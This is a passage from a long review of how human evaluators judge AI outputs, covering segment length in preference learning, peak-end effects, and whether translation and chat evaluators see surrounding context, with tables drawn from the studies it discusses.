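|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
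| Wording of the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Every attempt to push people towards partial return worked. Displaying regret and training people in it also pushed them towards regret, but the other two attempts to do so had no significant effect. In all four control groups, people's answers already matched regret better than partial return, so there was less room to increase the match with regret. The control groups' answers also support the earlier finding that people consider what might happen after a segment ends when nobody tells them otherwise.

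Fatigue may be another reason why the regret training didn't carry over to the spaceship game. Participants trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return (2.4 versus 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Most of them still found it fairly easy to focus, so any evaluator overload was mild. The groups were also very small, and in the wording experiment the researchers excluded 33 of 60 people for failing comprehension or attention checks.

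Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some participants "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make them consider the outcome, including luck. The new wording had no significant effect of that kind, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret, which ignores luck.

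Getting people's answers to match the formula more closely didn't always produce a better agent. Training people in partial return made their answers fit that formula much better, but agents that learned from those answers did worse than agents that learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the weaknesses of partial return. In most of the other comparisons, the influenced answers led to better agents.

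Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they are changing how people express what they want without changing what they want. They could check the results because they had taught every participant the same rewards. A developer using real evaluators doesn't know the rewards and is asking people to learn them. If training makes the answers more consistent, the developer can't easily tell whether people are expressing their preferences more clearly or have stopped expressing some of them.

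The participants' own views suggest that this is a concern. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always, those trained in regret averaged 6.3 and those trained in partial return averaged 4.2. The second group often thought the rule they were following was wrong. An evaluator who had learned the partial-return rule well would choose the car about to hit the wall over the car that got away with a scrape.

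## How long a clip should be when viewing time is fixed

In a fixed amount of time, an evaluator can watch many short clips or a few long ones. Christiano and colleagues chose their clip length based on experience. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) derived a formula for this trade-off while developing a method that trains an agent directly on comparisons of segments, without a reward model.

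The evaluator is assumed to add up the rewards in a segment, then add a guess about how much more the agent will collect if it carries on in the same way. Regret instead assumes perfect play from that point on. A longer segment leaves less of the future to guess. But with viewing time fixed, the evaluator sees fewer segments, and a small sample may happen to show the agent at its best or worst.

### The error bound

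The aim is to estimate the agent's average score over all the segments it could produce, using only the ones the evaluator watched. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is off by no more than

(1/(1−γ)) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

The symbols mean the following:

- L is the number of steps in a segment.
- N is the number of steps the evaluator watches before each update of the agent.
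- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward ten steps away for 35%.
- ν (nu) is the most by which the evaluator's guess about the future can be wrong.
- δ (delta) is the largest chance we accept that the error exceeds the bound.

The reward for each step is between 0 and 1, so the highest possible score is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). When γ is 0.9, scores range from 0 to 10.

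A comparison shows two segments and takes 2L steps to watch, so N steps are enough for N/(2L) comparisons. The proof averages that many scores. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If you average n independent scores that all lie between 0 and B, the result is within B · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. Putting in 1/(1−γ) for B and N/(2L) for n gives the first term of the bound. (Segments cut from the same attempt resemble one another, so in practice the independence is only approximate.)

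The second term comes from the evaluator's guess, which applies from the segment's last step. That step is L − 1 steps after the first, so the guess is multiplied by γ^(L−1). An error of at most ν in the guess can therefore shift the score by at most γ^(L−1) · ν.

The first term is random error, which halves when the viewer watches four times as much. The second is systematic error, because Assmus and colleagues allow for every guess being wrong in the same direction. Longer segments reduce this error, but watching more segments of the same length does not.

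### A worked example

The table uses γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ν = 5, so the evaluator's guess can be wrong by half the range of scores. The middle columns show the two terms for a budget of 10,000 steps. Some totals differ from the sum of the terms by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Segment length L | First term, N = 10,000 | Second term | Bound, N = 10,000 | Bound, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.61 |
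| 5 | 0.43 | 3.28 | 3.71 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.94 | 2.54 | 3.86 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.53 | 3.39 |
| 34 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 1.27 | 3.70 |
| 50 | 1.36 | 0.03 | 1.39 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 | 6.07 |

With a budget of 10,000 steps, the bound is lowest when segments are 34 steps long, which allows 147 comparisons. With 1,000 steps, it is lowest at about 20 steps, which allows only 25. Shorter segments work better with a smaller budget because longer ones would further reduce the already small number of comparisons.

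The exact length is not critical. With 10,000 steps, any length from 27 to 45 gives a bound within 5% of the lowest. The bound is also a worst case, so the length that minimises it may not minimise the actual error.

The best segment length depends at least as much on how well the evaluator can guess as on the budget. If ν falls from 5 to 1, the best length for 10,000 steps drops from 34 to about 15. If the evaluator guesses perfectly, ν is zero, the second term disappears and the best segment is a single step. That length would be an odd choice for human evaluators, because they would have to guess perfectly from a still picture.

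### The HalfCheetah test

Assmus and colleagues tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose attempts last 1,000 steps. They tried segments of 5 to 40 steps, in increments of 5, with six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. They averaged the results over 4,000 training runs with different random seeds. The best length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts.

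All the preferences were simulated. To score what came after a segment, the program used the actual rewards the agent later collected in the same attempt, not an estimate. Changing where the segment ended therefore only shifted rewards from one part of the score to the other. Apart from a small adjustment for segments near the end of an attempt, a segment starting at step 200 got the same score whether it was 5 steps long or 40.

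The second term of the bound, which describes a person's mistaken guesses, can't explain why longer segments did better with larger budgets. The cause may be the learning method, which uses each answer to adjust every action in the segment. The experiment supports the idea that the best length depends on the budget, but it provides little evidence about whether human misjudgment is the reason.

The budgets also required far more answers than people could supply. For each pair of segments, the researchers drew 50 simulated answers to estimate how strongly evaluators would prefer one to the other. Even on the smallest budget, with 20-step segments, that comes to about 700,000 answers over a training run, compared with the 700 that Christiano and colleagues collected for each robot task.

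Two further experiments compared segments with whole attempts while keeping the amount viewed equal. In the first, Assmus and colleagues trained three simulated robots on attempts of increasing length. As attempts got longer, their segment-based method performed the same or better, while the methods that compared whole attempts usually performed the same or worse. The methods also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of segment length.

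In the second, they trained a language model to write less offensive text by comparing either single sentences or whole passages. When they lengthened the passages from 64 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), training on sentences reduced offensiveness faster and training on whole passages reduced it more slowly. A program called Detoxify judged the text by scoring each sentence on its own, so it would probably miss a sentence that is offensive only because of the one before it.

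### Other simulated tests of length

Knox and colleagues reached a different answer in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They used 30 versions of the delivery game, segments of 1 to 20 moves, and between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, they ranked the segment lengths by performance and measured how closely that ranking matched the order from shortest to longest. A value of 1 means that longer segments always performed better, and 0 means no relationship between length and performance.

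| Simulated evaluator | Average match | Effect of longer segments |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, no mistakes | 0.80 | Large improvement |
| Partial return, with random mistakes | 0.51 | Some improvement |
| Regret, no mistakes | 0.25 | No significant effect |
| Regret, with random mistakes | 0.47 | Slight improvement |

Knox and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons instead of the viewing time, so longer segments never hurt on average. A pair of 20-move segments counted the same as a pair of single moves, although it takes 20 times as long to watch. If viewing time were fixed, the choice would be between 1,000 pairs of three-move segments and 300 pairs of ten-move segments.

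The results still fit the formula reasonably well. If the number of comparisons is fixed, the first term no longer grows with length, so longer segments cannot hurt. They should help most when the evaluator ignores what happens after the segment, as someone judging by partial return does, and make no difference when the evaluator accounts for the future perfectly, as the error-free regret evaluator did.

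*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) held viewing time fixed. The study cut each 100-step attempt into between 1 and 100 equal segments. A simulated evaluator judged every segment, so it always saw the whole attempt and only the number of judgments changed. It rated segments one at a time instead of comparing pairs.

In one version, the evaluator gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the chance of a thumbs up was the logistic function of the segment's total reward. Shorter segments worked far better. To see why, suppose one agent earns 0.5 per step and another earns 0.4. Over 100 steps, their totals are 50 and 40, and both almost always get a thumbs up, so the ratings can't be used to tell them apart. Over five steps, their totals are 2.5 and 2, and they get a thumbs up 92% and 88% of the time, a difference that a program can detect with enough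 ratings.

Du and colleagues prove that the reward an agent loses while learning depends on the factor exp(H·r/(2m)), where H is the length of an attempt, r is the largest reward per step and m is the number of segments. With the values in their experiments, the factor is about 72 billion for one segment, 3.5 for 20 segments and 1.3 for 100. The measured losses also rose sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1.

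In the other version, where the evaluator reported each segment's total reward with some random error, the number of segments made almost no difference. Cutting an attempt into more segments gives more numbers, but each describes less of the attempt, and these effects nearly cancel when the goal is to estimate the total. So very coarse answers, such as a thumbs up, can make short segments look better even when people judge them no more accurately.

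Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, proved similar results for tasks with too many possible situations to list. For thumbs-up-or-down ratings, they also let the program choose where to cut each attempt. Their performance guarantee was best for equal segments, and cutting according to what was happening had no substantial benefit. But their model, like Du and colleagues', assumes that a segment that stops halfway through a turn is as easy to rate as one that shows the whole turn.

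The studies seem to contradict one another mainly because they hold different things fixed and give the evaluator different abilities:

| Study | Held fixed | What the evaluator reports | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assmus and colleagues | Steps watched | Preference based on rewards seen and expected | In between, and longer with a bigger budget |
| Knox and colleagues | Number of comparisons | Preference based on partial return or regret | Longer, or no difference |
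| Du and colleagues, thumbs | Steps watched | Thumbs up or down | Short |
| Du and colleagues, totals | Steps watched | Total reward with random error | Almost no difference |

### Time to get oriented

Unlike real people, these simulated evaluators need no time to work out what is on the screen. We can add that time to Assmus and colleagues' formula. If an evaluator needs the equivalent of 20 steps to get oriented in each segment, a comparison takes 2L + 40 steps instead of 2L. With the values from the worked example, the best length then rises from 34 to 36 steps for a budget of 10,000 steps, and from 21 to 24 for a budget of 1,000.

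Orientation time greatly reduces the number of comparisons, but it does so at every clip length, so it only slightly changes which length is best. The calculation assumes that people who spend this time end up understanding the scene. If some clips are too short to understand at all, people will make mistakes on them however long they think.

Forgetting, by contrast, would favour shorter segments if it made errors grow with length. The formula leaves this out, because in it an evaluator remembers every reward equally well, whether the segment is 5 steps long or 5,000. The best-known evidence on how people sum up a long experience comes from psychology.

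### Peaks, endings and duration

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues in which people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

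Psychologists explain such choices with the *peak–end rule*, which holds that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its final moment. A related idea, *duration neglect*, is that the experience's length has little influence on that judgment. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* cites evidence for duration neglect involving medical pain and unpleasant sounds.

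In another early study, described in *From Experience to Memory*, people watched short films without a plot and moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt from moment to moment. Afterwards they rated each film as a whole. The best predictors of these overall ratings were the peak of the moment-to-moment ratings, their end, and a weighted average of the two.

Evaluators could make large systematic errors if they judged each robot by averaging the worst and last moments of its clip. Suppose two robots each appear in a 12-second clip and lose 4 points for every second of stumbling. Robot A walks well for ten seconds and then stumbles for two, losing 8 points. Robot B stumbles for ten seconds and then walks well for two, losing 40. Evaluators would score A at −4 and B at −2, and so prefer B even though it lost five times as many points. In a one-second clip, the worst moment,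 the last moment and the total are nearly the same, so judging this way would cause little error.

The effect may not be so strong for clips of a simulated robot. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews when the peak–end rule holds. The classic experiments involved strong feelings such as pain, and the evidence from everyday experiences is weaker. When people in three national samples rated a whole day, the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted their ratings, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Watching a simulated robot is probably more like an ordinary day than like holding a hand in ice water.

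The rule works best when people give their rating soon after the experience, and it weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks later. Evaluators of clips usually answer within seconds, so the timing favours the rule.

People in these studies were also asked about their own feelings, where there is no correct answer to compare with. Someone evaluating a robot may even be right to favour good endings, because a robot that finishes upright will probably do better in the next few seconds than one that finishes in a stumble. Participants in the delivery game gave a lot of weight to where the van ended up, and forgetting is an unlikely reason because most segments were three moves long. With longer clips, a preference for good endings could come from foresight or poor memory, and the evaluator's choice alone wouldn't show which.

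### Accuracy over longer stretches of video

The most detailed figures on human accuracy over long stretches of video come from a test that was designed for AI models but also given to people. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents this test, which has multiple-choice questions about 100 videos averaging 109 minutes. For each question, the paper identifies the shortest continuous stretch of video that contains all the evidence needed to answer it.

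On the 1,618 questions that rely on images alone, people answered 90.7% correctly when the evidence spanned less than half a minute and 74.5% when it spanned more than an hour. On a second set of questions that need both images and sound, accuracy fell from about 83% to 71.1%.

He and colleagues warn against concluding that longer evidence alone makes people less accurate. Questions also differ in the kind of reasoning they need and in how tempting the wrong answers are. Their results by question type show how much this matters:

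| Type of question (images only) | Average stretch of evidence | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Putting events in order | 32.3 min | 90.8% |
| Counting | 31.4 min | 74.3% |
| Finding when something happens | 17.1 min | 96.4% |
| Working out someone's intentions | 5.9 min | 80.9% |
| Describing a scene | 1.3 min | 93.9% |

People did much better at ordering events than at counting them, although the two kinds of question need almost the same amount of video. Counting is probably harder because missing a single event gives the wrong answer, while someone can often put four events in order after seeing each just once. An evaluator who has to report how many times a robot dropped something has the same problem, but can miss a few drops and still be right if the task is only to say which of two robots dropped things more often.

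The people who wrote the questions could skip around the video and rewatch parts of it. Reviewers later corrected 2.1% of their answers to the images-only questions with the shortest evidence and 2.1% of those with the longest, and the rate didn't rise steadily in between. This suggests that rewatching can make up for some of the difficulty of long videos, though the reviewers may also have missed more mistakes in them.

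### Strain from short and long clips

Short clips can be tiring too. In *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026), 25 people played a two-minute shooting game three times and labelled recordings of their play for how excited they had felt. In one session they labelled the entire recording. In the other two they labelled only the clips where a program predicted that their excitement had changed, and the researchers joined the labelled parts with straight lines to fill in the rest. The clips lasted at least 5 seconds and 7.4 on average. Participants watched each clip once before labelling it in one of these two sessions, but not in the other.

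Many participants found labelling the full recording exhausting or monotonous, but cutting it into clips did not help much by itself. Nine participants said clips without a preview were stressful or difficult because they had to react immediately.

| Method | Named best | Named worst |
|---|---|---|
| Entire recording | 7 | 10 |
| Clips without preview | 2 | 12 |
| Clips with preview | 16 | 3 |

The votes for the best method differed significantly from an even split, but the votes for the worst narrowly missed significance (p = 0.069). Participants rated clips with a preview as taking significantly less mental and physical effort than the full recording, and they felt more confident in their labels when using clips with a preview than with either of the other methods.

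The preview showed the same clip, so it added no information about what came before or after. It gave participants a chance to understand the clip before they had to respond. In Assmus and colleagues' formula, a second viewing would be wasted because it uses up steps without adding a new segment. But a second viewing may be more useful than another clip if it lets people judge accurately where they would otherwise have guessed.

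The preview took extra time. The clips covered about 68% of a recording on average, so watching them twice could take 136% of its length. The method saves time only when the clips cover less than half of the recording, which happened in 3 of 50 sessions. One participant thought the extra confidence wasn't worth the time, while the other 24 didn't mention any loss of efficiency.

Moon and colleagues measured strain and confidence, which are different from accuracy. Their participants also labelled their own feelings continuously, which requires faster reactions than choosing between two robots after both videos end. An evaluator who can replay a clip before answering, as in Kharyal and colleagues' study of Hopper, already has the equivalent of a preview.

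### What simulated evaluators can show about length

A simulated evaluator can show how much a learning program learns from an answer about a 5-step clip compared with an answer about a 50-step clip. Researchers have to set the evaluator's error rate at each length before the experiment starts, so the results can't show how often people answer wrongly at those lengths.

Researchers have modeled the effect of segment length on evaluators' reliability differently. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule, evaluators become more reliable as segments get longer. Assmus and colleagues scaled the rewards to remove this advantage when their simulated evaluators compared whole attempts. If one agent earned 0.1 more reward per step than another, those evaluators chose it 73% of the time, whether the attempts lasted 200 steps or 1,000.

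Both choices are defensible for some purposes. Assmus and colleagues wanted to compare training methods without making the evaluator more reliable on longer tasks. But the evaluator doesn't become less reliable as the video gets longer in either experiment, so neither could have detected evaluator overload.

Researchers could make a simulated evaluator forget or overweight the ending, but they would first need to measure how much people do so. They could then run the simulation thousands of times using the measured error rates, which they can't do with people.

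## Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

Translation researchers have asked real people to judge the same system's work with and without its context, the kind of comparison that is missing for robot clips. This research grew out of a dispute over a Microsoft system that translates Chinese news into English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that the system's translations were as good as professional ones.

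Their evaluators were bilingual crowd workers. Each saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, so evaluators did not see the rest of the article.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| New human translation | 68.5 |
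| Google translation corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Older human translation of the same articles | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between machine and human scores. The results in the top two rows met that definition, but failing to find a difference does not show that two translations are equally good.

The researchers carefully limited random error. Each average comes from at least 1,827 ratings. They repeated the test on the same sentences and then on three new samples, and mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive workers. But every round used isolated sentences, so repeating the test could not reveal errors that show only when two sentences are read together.

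### The same translations as whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the human and machine translations from Microsoft's study, both as single sentences and as whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. For *adequacy*, four translators read the Chinese and chose the English version that better expressed its meaning. For *fluency*, four others saw only the two English versions and chose the better English. Both groups could also declare a tie.

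| Question | Unit | Chose machine | Tie | Chose human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 103 (50%) | 19 (9%) | 86 (41%) |
| Adequacy | Article | 74 (37%) | 22 (11%) | 104 (52%) |
| Fluency | Sentence | 66 (32%) | 36 (17%) | 106 (51%) |
| Fluency | Article | 44 (22%) | 57 (29%) | 99 (50%) |

On adequacy, the translators had no significant preference between the human and machine versions of single sentences (p = 0.244), but they significantly preferred the human version of whole articles. On fluency, they preferred the human version of both sentences and articles. Seeing the whole article mainly turned votes for the machine into ties.

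The article rows combine four people's votes, but the sentence rows combine only two people's. Läubli and colleagues discarded the other sentence votes because those evaluators had also read some of the same sentences in full articles. The two remaining sentence evaluators for adequacy also judged articles, where they chose the human version 49 times and the machine version 36 times, so the change in preference doesn't come only from comparing different people. With the discarded votes included, the sentence result is almost even, at 179 for the machine and 184 for the human. That still shows no preference for either, but it makes the effect of context look smaller.

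Läubli and colleagues tested each row against an even split but did not test whether the sentence and article rows differ from each other. If we leave out ties and treat every vote as independent, a shift as large as the one in adequacy would happen by chance about 1% of the time, and one as large as the shift in fluency about 16%. Both figures are probably too low, because several people judged the same articles. The evidence that context changed the verdict is therefore fairly good for adequacy and weak for fluency.

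### An error that a single sentence hides

One six-sentence article was about a Chinese app. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who reads Chinese could reject "Twitter" from a single sentence, because the original name refers to WeChat. The other two names look passable on their own. A fluency evaluator, who saw no Chinese, would have had no reason to object to any of the three names without seeing them in the same article.

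Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, without access to the name it had used for the app in earlier sentences. The human translator could read the whole article. Inconsistent names are therefore mostly a machine error, and evaluators who see sentences without their context miss more of the machine's mistakes than the translator's.

Suppose a human translation and a machine translation of an article each contain two ordinary mistakes, and the machine translation also renders a name inconsistently. Evaluators who see one sentence at a time miss the inconsistency, find two mistakes in each translation, and call it a tie. This error systematically favours the machine. Similarly, a chat reply that contradicts an earlier turn can look fine to evaluators who don't see that turn.

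Läubli and colleagues argued that the gap between human and machine translation widened when raters judged whole articles partly because the machine had translated each sentence separately. A system that translates the whole article at once can keep names consistent, so single-sentence evaluation should overrate it less.

### Expertise and the original language

The parity result had other problems besides context. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence. The evaluators went through each article in order and could see the neighbouring sentences.

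The professionals separated the translations more clearly. Their rankings gave the human version a score of 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20. The researchers' rankings gave scores of 1.32 and 0.94, and that difference was not significant. The professionals also agreed with one another more (Cohen's kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the researchers). Everybody saw the sentences in order, so the experiment can't show how much the order and the neighbouring sentences helped.

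Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the test sentences had originally been written in English and then translated into Chinese, so the Microsoft system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's ratings using only sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation was rated significantly better than the system's.

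Raters could therefore see some of the human advantage in isolated sentences, and the parity result was partly due to the choice of test sentences. That choice doesn't explain the difference Läubli and colleagues found between sentences and articles, because they used only articles written in Chinese.

### How much context a translation needs

Castilho, Popović and Way (2020), in *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation*, surveyed native speakers about 300 sentences from reviews, subtitles and literature to find out how often a sentence can't be translated properly on its own. Castilho (2020) reports in *On the Same Page?* that over 33% of the sentences needed context beyond the sentence itself. Of those, 23%, or about 8% of all the sentences, needed more than two previous sentences. The usual reasons were ambiguous words, terminology and grammatical gender.

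Castilho and colleagues found that the problems, and the amount of context needed to solve them, depended strongly on the subject area and the target language, so these percentages don't apply to every kind of text. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, report that, in the same study, two previous sentences weren't enough for a strong majority of sentences in some subject areas. This is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 8%, unless the two accounts are based on different counts.

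A sentence that needs context can still be translated correctly without it if the translator or machine guesses right. Knowles and Lo describe an experiment by Voita, Sennrich and Titov that comes closer to counting hidden errors. Evaluators judged Russian translations of English subtitles first one sentence at a time, then in pairs of consecutive sentences. In 7% of the pairs, both sentences had seemed good alone but were judged bad together. The true rate may be higher, because some errors would show up only in a longer passage.

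### Agreement, effort and misjudgment

Giving evaluators a whole document creates other difficulties. Castilho hired five professional translators to judge machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese. Each scored 500 single sentences in random order and gave one score to each of 32 documents, which together contained another 500 sentences. The table shows the agreement (kappa) within each of the two original pairs of translators.

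| | Adequacy, sentences | Adequacy, documents | Fluency, sentences | Fluency, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Second pair | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The translators in each pair agreed less about the adequacy of documents than of sentences, and their agreement on documents was no better than chance. Castilho suggests this is because a document can contain excellent, reasonable and poor sentences, which translators may weigh differently when they give a single score. The fluency results were mixed. The study is small, and one translator in the first pair reported being distracted, so Castilho added a fifth translator as a check. Agreement on adequacy was still lower for documents.

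Scoring documents took less time overall than scoring sentences, because it required 32 sets of scores instead of 500. The four translators with usable timings saved between a third and nearly three quarters of their time. But the five translators found documents more tiring, rating them 1.8 and sentences 3.2 on a scale from 1 ("very tiring") to 6 ("not tiring at all"). They were also slightly less confident that they had recognised every problem when scoring documents. This looks like evaluator overload, although the study did not measure how many errors they missed.

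The single sentences caused misjudgments of another kind. One sentence, from a football report, used "fired" for a shot, "box" for the penalty area and "Hazard" for a player. One translator noticed the football terms and said the translation conveyed none of the meaning, while two others said it conveyed all of it. One of those two couldn't tell whether "Hazard" was a name.

Another sentence began "It would see employees enjoy a three-day weekend". An earlier sentence made clear that "it" was a plan for a four-day working week. Without seeing that earlier sentence, one translator gave the Portuguese version full marks, while another gave it low marks because there was too little context to translate "it". They disagreed because the missing context left them to decide whether to assume an ambiguous translation was correct.

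If two evaluators both give a translation the benefit of the doubt, they will agree but may both be wrong. High agreement on isolated sentences is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, Castilho (2021) compared scoring random single sentences, scoring sentences within their document, and giving each whole document one score. Knowles and Lo report that agreement was highest for random sentences and lowest for whole documents, but that the translators preferred to score sentences in context. Castilho suspected that evaluators agreed more on random sentences partly because they were more forgiving when they couldn't check the context.

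### Evidence that context seldom decides the score

*Context is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (Kim, 2025) questions both the percentages and the importance of context. Three professional translators labelled 809 English sentences, each paired with a Korean translation, by how much context they needed. The translators often disagreed about whether a sentence needed no context or only nearby sentences.

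In one example, the writer had bought something that couldn't be altered and so "had to design around it". A translator will say that this sentence stands alone if they accept a Korean pronoun for "it", but not if they think Korean needs the noun, which they would have to find in an earlier sentence. It is fair to object that the 33% figure, like any estimate of how many sentences need context, depends on where evaluators draw this line.

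Kim then had two of the translators rate 300 more sentences on nine features, including tone, terminology and consistent reference. Every sentence had at least one relevant feature, and Kim concluded that context matters for all sentences, even "hi". The 100% figure also depends on the method, because tone may matter in a sentence that readers would judge the same way on its own.

Kim's stronger evidence comes from the translators' overall scores. Differences in the nine features explained only 11% of the variation in these scores, but adding a separate rating of the sentence itself raised this to 54%. Most of the variation Kim could explain therefore came from how good the sentence was.

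However, the translators could read the whole document while rating each sentence. If a pronoun was wrong in context, they may have lowered the sentence rating for it, and the analysis would count that effect of context as an effect of the sentence. Nobody rated the translations without context, so the study can't show how many judgments would have changed. Its results still make it unlikely that context dominates ordinary scores, at least for these two evaluators and this pair of languages.

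### What happens when evaluators see the neighbouring sentences

The large translation campaign that the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs every year provides more evidence about how context affects scores. After the 2018 dispute, WMT began showing evaluators sentences in document order.

Knowles and Lo studied how bad sentences affected the scores of neighbouring sentences in WMT's 2022 data. As a quality check, the organisers had copied some excerpts and replaced words in a few sentences with unrelated text. Evaluators scored both versions. On average, they scored an untouched sentence 1.9 points lower than in the original excerpt if it came after a damaged one, and 0.26 points higher if it came before any damage. The most common change was zero in both cases.

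So context affected the average slightly, but many individual scores did not change, as Kim's results would suggest. The effect did not appear for English to Japanese, or in comparable data from 2021. It's also unclear whether the lower scores were more accurate. Evaluators may have noticed a real inconsistency with the damaged text, or the nonsense may have put them in a harsher mood, in which case showing the context would have caused an error.

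Context also makes it harder to compare systems fairly. With random single sentences, each evaluator can score translations from every system, so a lenient evaluator raises every system's scores. With longer excerpts, an evaluator may see only a few systems. Suppose a lenient evaluator gives 85 to a translation that a strict one would give 65. If each scores a different system, two equally good systems will appear 20 points apart.

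Knowles and Lo found large differences between evaluators who had all scored the same calibration set of up to 100 sentences. One never gave a score below 52, and another used only scores from 83 to 87. The typical rank correlation between two evaluators ranged from 0.14 to 0.48, depending on the languages. They suggest using the calibration set to adjust for each person's average score and spread. This corrects for leniency, but it can't make the scores of someone who uses only a few points on the scale comparable with those of someone who uses all of it.

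How the context appears on screen may matter too. Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021), in *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*, compared WMT's 2019 and 2020 campaigns. In 2019, evaluators scored one sentence at a time without being able to go back, then scored the whole document. In 2020, the whole document stayed on screen during scoring, and evaluators could change earlier scores. The agreement figures are kappas that count two scores as equal if they are within 15 points.

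| | 2019, one sentence on screen | 2020, whole document on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on document scores | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on average sentence scores | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Time for 200 sentences | 66 min | 111 min |

Showing the whole document coincided with better agreement on document scores and worse agreement on sentence scores. The improvement is uncertain because, by another measure that counts the size of every difference, agreement on document scores fell from 0.34 to 0.28 in the four languages used in both years. The two campaigns also used different articles and systems, so the interface may not have caused any of these changes.

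Evaluators spent 37% longer on short documents and 74% longer on long ones, which suggests that they were reading the context, but they revised only 1.9% of their sentence scores. In 2019, the time they spent on the final document score stopped rising once documents passed about 20 sentences. Grundkiewicz and colleagues think that the amount of text may have overloaded evaluators and led them to settle for safe scores.

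### Small effects and close rankings

An effect that leaves most scores unchanged can still determine which of two similar systems scores higher. Suppose 7% of a system's translated sentences contain an error that only context reveals. If evaluators see the context and take 30 points off each of those sentences, the system's average falls by 2.1 points, even though the other 93% of scores don't change.

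In Microsoft's test, this would lower the machine's score from 69.0 to 66.9, below the human translation's 68.5, provided the human translator made no such errors. It would barely change the comparison with Google Translate, which was about 15 points behind. Kim's finding that context explains little of the variation in scores is therefore compatible with the preference for human translations that Läubli and colleagues found. Kim thinks document-level evaluation remains important for telling the better systems apart.

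The results on agreement conflict less once we separate seeing a document from giving it a single score. Läubli and colleagues' evaluators saw two versions of an article and only had to say which was better. Castilho's translators had to give about 15 sentences a single score on a four-point scale. Their poor agreement is a reason to avoid that kind of score, not to hide the document from someone scoring a sentence.

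Knowles and Lo favour scoring each sentence with its context visible. This also produces many more scores than scoring whole documents for the same amount of reading, which helps distinguish systems of similar quality. Leaving out the document score seems to lose little information, since document scores had a correlation of 0.92 with average sentence scores in the 2020 campaign. By 2022, WMT was asking evaluators to score excerpts of about ten consecutive sentences, with up to ten source sentences shown on either side. Excerpts limit the amount of reading but can miss the passage where a problem lies.

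## Chat replies judged without earlier turns or later consequences

A chat reply depends on the messages before it, much as a translated sentence depends on the article around it. The user then responds and may act on the reply. An evaluator who sees only the reply misses both the earlier messages and these consequences. If a chatbot recommends *Titanic*, the evaluator can't tell whether the user mentioned five messages earlier that they had seen it, or whether they went on to watch it and loved it.

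### Earlier messages left out

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied how much of a conversation crowd workers could read before judging a reply. They used 40 conversations in which someone asks for a film recommendation. People wrote both sides of these conversations, including the "system" replies.

Three workers judged each reply in each condition. For relevance, they decided whether the recommended film fitted the user's request. For usefulness, they rated on a three-point scale how much the reply helped the user. Only the usefulness raters saw the user's next message, and they saw it in every condition.

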